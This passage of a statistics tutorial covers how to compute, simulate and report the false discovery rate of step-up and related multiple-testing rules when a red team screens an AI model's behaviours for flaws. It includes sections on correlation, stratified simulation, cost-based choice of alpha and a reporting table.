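| 120 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.047 |
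| 200 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| 600 | 0.034 | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

With 20 obvious flaws, a typical list has about 24 entries, nearly four of them false. The grid needs more than the two extremes of flaw strength. In the row for 600 flaws, obvious flaws and uniform p-values both give an FDR of about 0.035, but a mixture of the two gives 0.105, above the target.

In this case the grid has found the true maximum. With 20 or more flaws, m0 is at most 1,980, so the FDR is at most 1,980 × 0.000075 = 0.1485, and 20 obvious flaws reach this bound. With fewer than 20 flaws, R practically never passes 200, so the ratio only rises over the ranks that matter. Obvious flaws are then the worst case, and 19 of them give a lower FDR of 0.144.

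### Exact calculation

For a rule with less convenient critical values, the team needs the probability of each value of R. Roquain and Villers give a formula for independent probes in a model where each behaviour is flawless with probability π0. Let F(t) be the chance that a flaw's p-value is at most t, and let G(t) = π0t + (1 − π0)F(t) be the same chance for a randomly chosen probe. For a step-up rule,

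FDR = π0m × Σ (t_k/k) × P(R = k), summed over k from 1 to m,

P(R = k) = C(m−1, k−1) × G(t_k)^(k−1) × Ψ(1 − G(t_m), …, 1 − G(t_(k+1))).

The first two factors of P(R = k) cover the k − 1 other probes whose p-values are at or below t_k. The function Ψ covers the remaining m − k probes, whose p-values must be large enough that no later rank meets its critical value. Ψ(b_1, …, b_n) is the probability that, among n independent uniform numbers, the smallest is at most b_1, the second smallest at most b_2, and so on.

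Steck's recursion computes Ψ. It starts with the probability that all n numbers are at most b_n, then subtracts the cases that break an earlier limit, sorted by the first limit broken:

Ψ(b_1, …, b_n) = b_n^n − Σ C(n, j) × (b_n − b_(j+1))^(n−j) × Ψ(b_1, …, b_j), summed over j from 0 to n − 2.

With two true nulls, BH at α = 0.1 has critical values of 0.05 and 0.1. It flags nothing if the smaller p-value is above 0.05 and the larger is above 0.1. The probability of this is 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.9, so BH makes a false discovery with probability 0.1, which matches the theory.

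The same calculation gives the whole distribution of the false discovery proportion. In this model, if a step-up rule flags k behaviours, the number of false discoveries among them is binomial with k trials and success probability π0t_k/G(t_k).

Calculating the FDR of a step-down rule takes two counts, K and L. To find K, we set one true null aside and run the rule on the other probes. If it flags K − 1 of them, the rule will flag the null exactly when the null's p-value is at most t_K. L is the length of the full list when the null is flagged. To find it, we run the rule on the other probes again with every critical value moved up one rank, and add 1 for the null. The FDR is m0 times the average of t_K/L. Roquain and Villers also express the joint distribution of K and L through Ψ.

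For a step-up-down rule that starts at rank s, Blanchard and colleagues combine the step-up and step-down calculations. The probability of each list length below s is the same as under a step-up rule with critical values capped at t_s, while longer lists have the same probabilities as under a step-down rule with critical values that are all at least t_s.

If the number of flaws varies between simulated models, averaging the results can hide a narrow peak in the FDR. When each of the 2,000 behaviours has a 1% chance of an obvious flaw, the three-part rule has an FDR of about 0.13, because many of the simulated models have fewer than 20 flaws. Blanchard and colleagues extended Steck's recursion to two groups of p-values, and their version can be used to calculate the FDR for an exact number of flaws.

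The recursions can give badly wrong answers on a computer. Steck's recursion subtracts nearly equal numbers, so the rounding error can be much larger than the answer. *Efficient Calculation of the Joint Distribution of Order Statistics* (von Schroeder and Dickhaus, 2018) gives an example with ten limits of 1/1,024 and one of 1/2. The true probability is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, but Steck's recursion in double precision returns about −2 × 10⁻²⁰. Bolshev's recursion, a common alternative, is even further off. Step-down calculations are most at risk because their limits depend on the early critical values and can be very small.

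Von Schroeder and Dickhaus recommend Noe's recursion, which adds only non-negative terms but is slower than the other two. With 400 true nulls and 400 real effects, their two-group version took about 27 minutes on a four-core computer. Roquain and Villers consider their own formulas practical up to about 1,000 tests; beyond that, simulation is easier.

### Simulation for larger screens

Each run of a simulation draws 2,000 p-values, applies the rule and records the false discovery proportion. The average over many runs estimates the FDR. Because the proportion lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so 10,000 runs give a standard error of at most 0.5/100 = 0.005. If the true FDR is 0.10, these limits fall to 0.3 and 0.003. An estimate of 0.149 is therefore clear evidence that the rule's FDR is above 0.10, but an estimate of 0.103 is not.

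When simulating a step-up rule with independent probes, recording m0 × t_R/R for each run instead of the false discovery proportion removes much of the noise. With 20 obvious flaws, this quantity is 0.1485 in almost every run of the three-part rule.

Two more checks take little extra work. The team should first run BH through the same code and check that its estimated FDR matches αm0/m. It should also re-run the combination with the highest estimated FDR using new random numbers, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If 50 combinations all had a true FDR of 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.003, the highest estimate would be about 0.107 on average.

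### Rescaling the rule to 0.10

Multiplying every critical value by 0.10/0.15 = 2/3 brings the quick bound down to 0.10. The rule becomes t_k = k/60,000 up to rank 20, k/20,000 up to rank 200, and 0.01 after that. With 20 obvious flaws, its FDR is 0.099.

For independent probes, the team could multiply the critical values by 0.673 instead of 2/3, since the exact worst-case FDR was 0.1485, not 0.15. The gain would be negligible, and some critical values would exceed BH's. With 2/3, the rule is self-consistent at α = 0.1, so its FDR also stays at or below 0.10 under positive regression dependence (PRDS).

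The rescaled rule flags only results that BH at 0.1 would also flag. The team might still prefer it because it never flags a p-value above 0.01 and its strict early critical values help with some kinds of correlation.

### Three kinds of correlation to simulate

The team can simulate one shared factor by giving each probe a test statistic aZ + √(1 − a²)e, where Z is a standard normal number shared by the whole run and e is a standard normal number drawn separately for each probe. Z might represent an error in the judge's calibration. The statistics for flaws also get a positive mean. For probes based on counts, the team can convert each statistic to a uniform number and then to the matching binomial count, which keeps every null p-value valid.

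If a is positive for every probe and the tests are one-sided, PRDS holds and the rescaled rule's FDR cannot exceed 0.10. The simulation still shows how far single runs differ from the average. The probes are independent once Z is fixed, so Roquain and Villers obtain exact results by averaging their formulas over Z.

They also warn against relying on formulas that assume infinitely many tests. For BH at 0.1 on a flawless model, such a formula gives an FDR of about 0.016 as the correlation approaches zero, whereas the FDR in any finite screen approaches 0.1.

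Suppose the 2,000 probes are 50 groups of 40 reworded prompts, and the prompts in each group share one p-value. In a flawless model, a single group with a p-value of 0.003 or less makes the original three-part rule flag 40 behaviours at once, bypassing the strict part of the rule. This raises the FDR from 0.05 to 0.15. The rescaled rule has an FDR of 0.10 in the same situation.

Flaws can move in the opposite direction to the true nulls. For example, a model's real flaws may be needless refusals, while most of the sound probes test for harmful compliance. A batch of prompts that makes the model more compliant will then hide the flaws and raise the counts of the sound probes. A simulation can reproduce this by giving the true nulls a positive value of *a* and the flaws a negative one, as Dobriban did in the counterexample for BH.

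The team has to vary the strength of the flaws again, because Z does not affect obvious flaws. Roquain and Villers work out the case of one true null and one flaw whose test statistics have a correlation of −1. With BH at α = 0.1, the FDR is 0.05 if the flaw is obvious, but it peaks at 0.075 when the mean of the flaw's test statistic is about 2.9 standard deviations.

A more extreme test shows the benefit of strict early critical values. Suppose 1,980 true nulls have independent p-values, and all 20 flaws have p-values of 0 unless some null's p-value is at or below the rule's first critical value, in which case the flaws' p-values are all 1. With the rescaled rule, this exception occurs in 3.2% of runs, and every discovery is then false. The rule's overall FDR is about 0.127. BH's first critical value is three times as high, so the exception occurs in 9.4% of runs and its FDR is about 0.18.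 No real screen behaves quite like this, but a rule that does well here depends less on the flaws showing up reliably.

Under any dependence between the tests, Guo and Bhaskara Rao's bound on the false discovery rate is 0.41 for the rescaled rule and 0.82 for BH at 0.1. If the team wants a guarantee of 0.10 under any dependence, dividing the rescaled critical values by a further 4.1 would lower the bound to that level.

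Simulations with correlated tests should always include some flaws. Wei shows that for any fixed number of two-sided tests, weak enough correlation puts BH's FDR strictly below α when the model has no flaws, so simulating only a flawless model would make correlation look harmless.

### Finding rare, bad draws

In the third design, most of the excess error can come from a few extreme values of Z. With a = 0.3 and a one-sided test, a true null is about 16 times as likely as usual to have a p-value of 0.0001 or less when Z = 3. But Z exceeds 3 in only about one run in 740, so there is a 26% chance that it never does in 1,000 ordinary runs. In the two-sided example by Lei at α = 0.01, every flag is false in roughly 0.06% of runs when the number of tests is very large. A simulation of 1,000 runs would include no such run more than half the time.

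Stratifying on the factor Z solves the problem. Dobriban divided the normal distribution into 1,000 slices of equal probability, drew Z once from each slice, simulated all the other randomness as usual and averaged the 1,000 results. Each slice gets its correct share of the draws, so the estimate is unbiased, and every batch includes one draw from the most extreme thousandth at each end.

Dobriban repeated this 100 times for each screen size. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR at α = 0.01 was 0.01036 (95% interval 0.01016 to 0.01056). With 5,000 and 10,000 tests, the intervals included 0.01, so even 100,000 simulated data sets were too few to determine whether BH exceeded its level at those sizes.

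Sun instead ran 300 simulations at each of many fixed values of Z and weighted the results by how likely each value is. This shows which values cause the errors. In Dobriban's design with 20,000 tests, about half of the flags are false when Z is 4, a value that Z exceeds about three times in 100,000 runs. If the worst values are this rare, the team should add extra runs at extreme values and weight them down to match how rarely those values occur.

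The noise reduction described above still works for a step-up rule when the probes are independent given Z. The team replaces t_R with the chance, given Z, that a true null's p-value is at most t_R. Sun derives this version for BH.

Even a well-stratified simulation of one factor cannot prove that a rule is safe under every correlation.

### Choosing α when missed flaws are expensive

Choosing the usual α = 0.1 makes avoiding false alarms the priority. A red team may worry more about missed flaws, because these can reach users, while a false alarm leads to some re-testing.

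Suppose that in the earlier screen of 5,000 probes with 50 responses each, 80 behaviours have flaws that affect 10% of responses, and the other 4,920 produce bad responses exactly 1% of the time. The last column is the number of false alarms plus 20 times the number of missed flaws, on the assumption that a missed flaw is as bad as 20 false alarms.

| Flag behaviours with at least | False alarms | Missed flaws | Total cost |
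|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bad responses | 0.7 | 34.5 | 691 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 20.0 | 408 |
| 3 | 68 | 8.9 | 247 |
| 2 | 440 | 2.7 | 494 |

The rule with the lowest loss flags every behaviour with at least three bad responses, although about half of those flags are false. BH at α = 0.1 usually requires at least five bad responses and misses 43% of the flaws. The team would have to raise α to about 0.6 for BH to use a threshold of three almost every time.

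Whether to loosen the cut-off further depends on the share of real flaws among the behaviours this would add, not on the share in the whole list. Of the behaviours with exactly three bad responses, 16% are real flaws, or about one for every five false alarms. Of those with exactly two, fewer than 2% are real flaws, or one for every 60 false alarms. If missing a real flaw is 20 times as bad as following up a false alarm, the behaviours with three bad responses are worth following up, but those with two are not.

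However, at a level of 0.6, a flawless model could be wrongly reported as having flaws in up to 60% of screens. The team should therefore treat the long list as a set of candidates and re-test them at a strict level, which here takes about 7,000 new responses. It must choose the cost ratio and both levels before seeing any data.

### What to report

The table fills in a report for the rescaled rule, assuming 50 responses per probe and a tolerated rate of 1%.

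| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Step-up, with t_k = k/60,000 to rank 20, k/20,000 to rank 200, then 0.01 |
| Number of probes | 2,000 |
| Dependence assumed | Independence or PRDS |
| Worst FDR found under that assumption | 0.10, for a flawless model with 50 blocks of 40 identical probes |
| Worst FDR found outside it | 0.127, with 20 flaws that vanish when a true null has a very small p-value |
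| Expected misses | About 9 of 20 flaws that affect 10% of responses, and 19 of 20 that affect 5% |

Results that come from simulation should also have a standard error and the number of runs.

The expected number of misses is easy to compute for a step-up rule when the probes are independent. If R is the number of flags after one flaw's p-value is replaced with 0, the rule catches that flaw with probability F(t_R), the chance that its original p-value is at most the critical value t_R. The rule therefore misses m1 × (1 − the average of F(t_R)) flaws on average, where m1 is the number of flaws. BH at 0.1 would also miss about 9 of the 20 larger flaws, so the strict early critical values cause almost no extra misses in this example.

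An average doesn't show how often a screen does badly. Von Schroeder and Dickhaus therefore also calculate the chance of finding at least 90% of the real effects. In one setting with 200 tests, about half of them real effects, the exact chance was 31%. An earlier simulation with 1,000 runs gave 27%.

Roquain and Villers also give formulas for the false non-discovery rate, the expected share of flaws among the behaviours that a rule doesn't flag. This rate can be low even for a weak screen. In the 5,000-probe example with a cut-off of five bad responses, only 0.7% of the unflagged behaviours are flawed, although the screen misses 43% of the flaws. The number of misses for each size of flaw is more informative.
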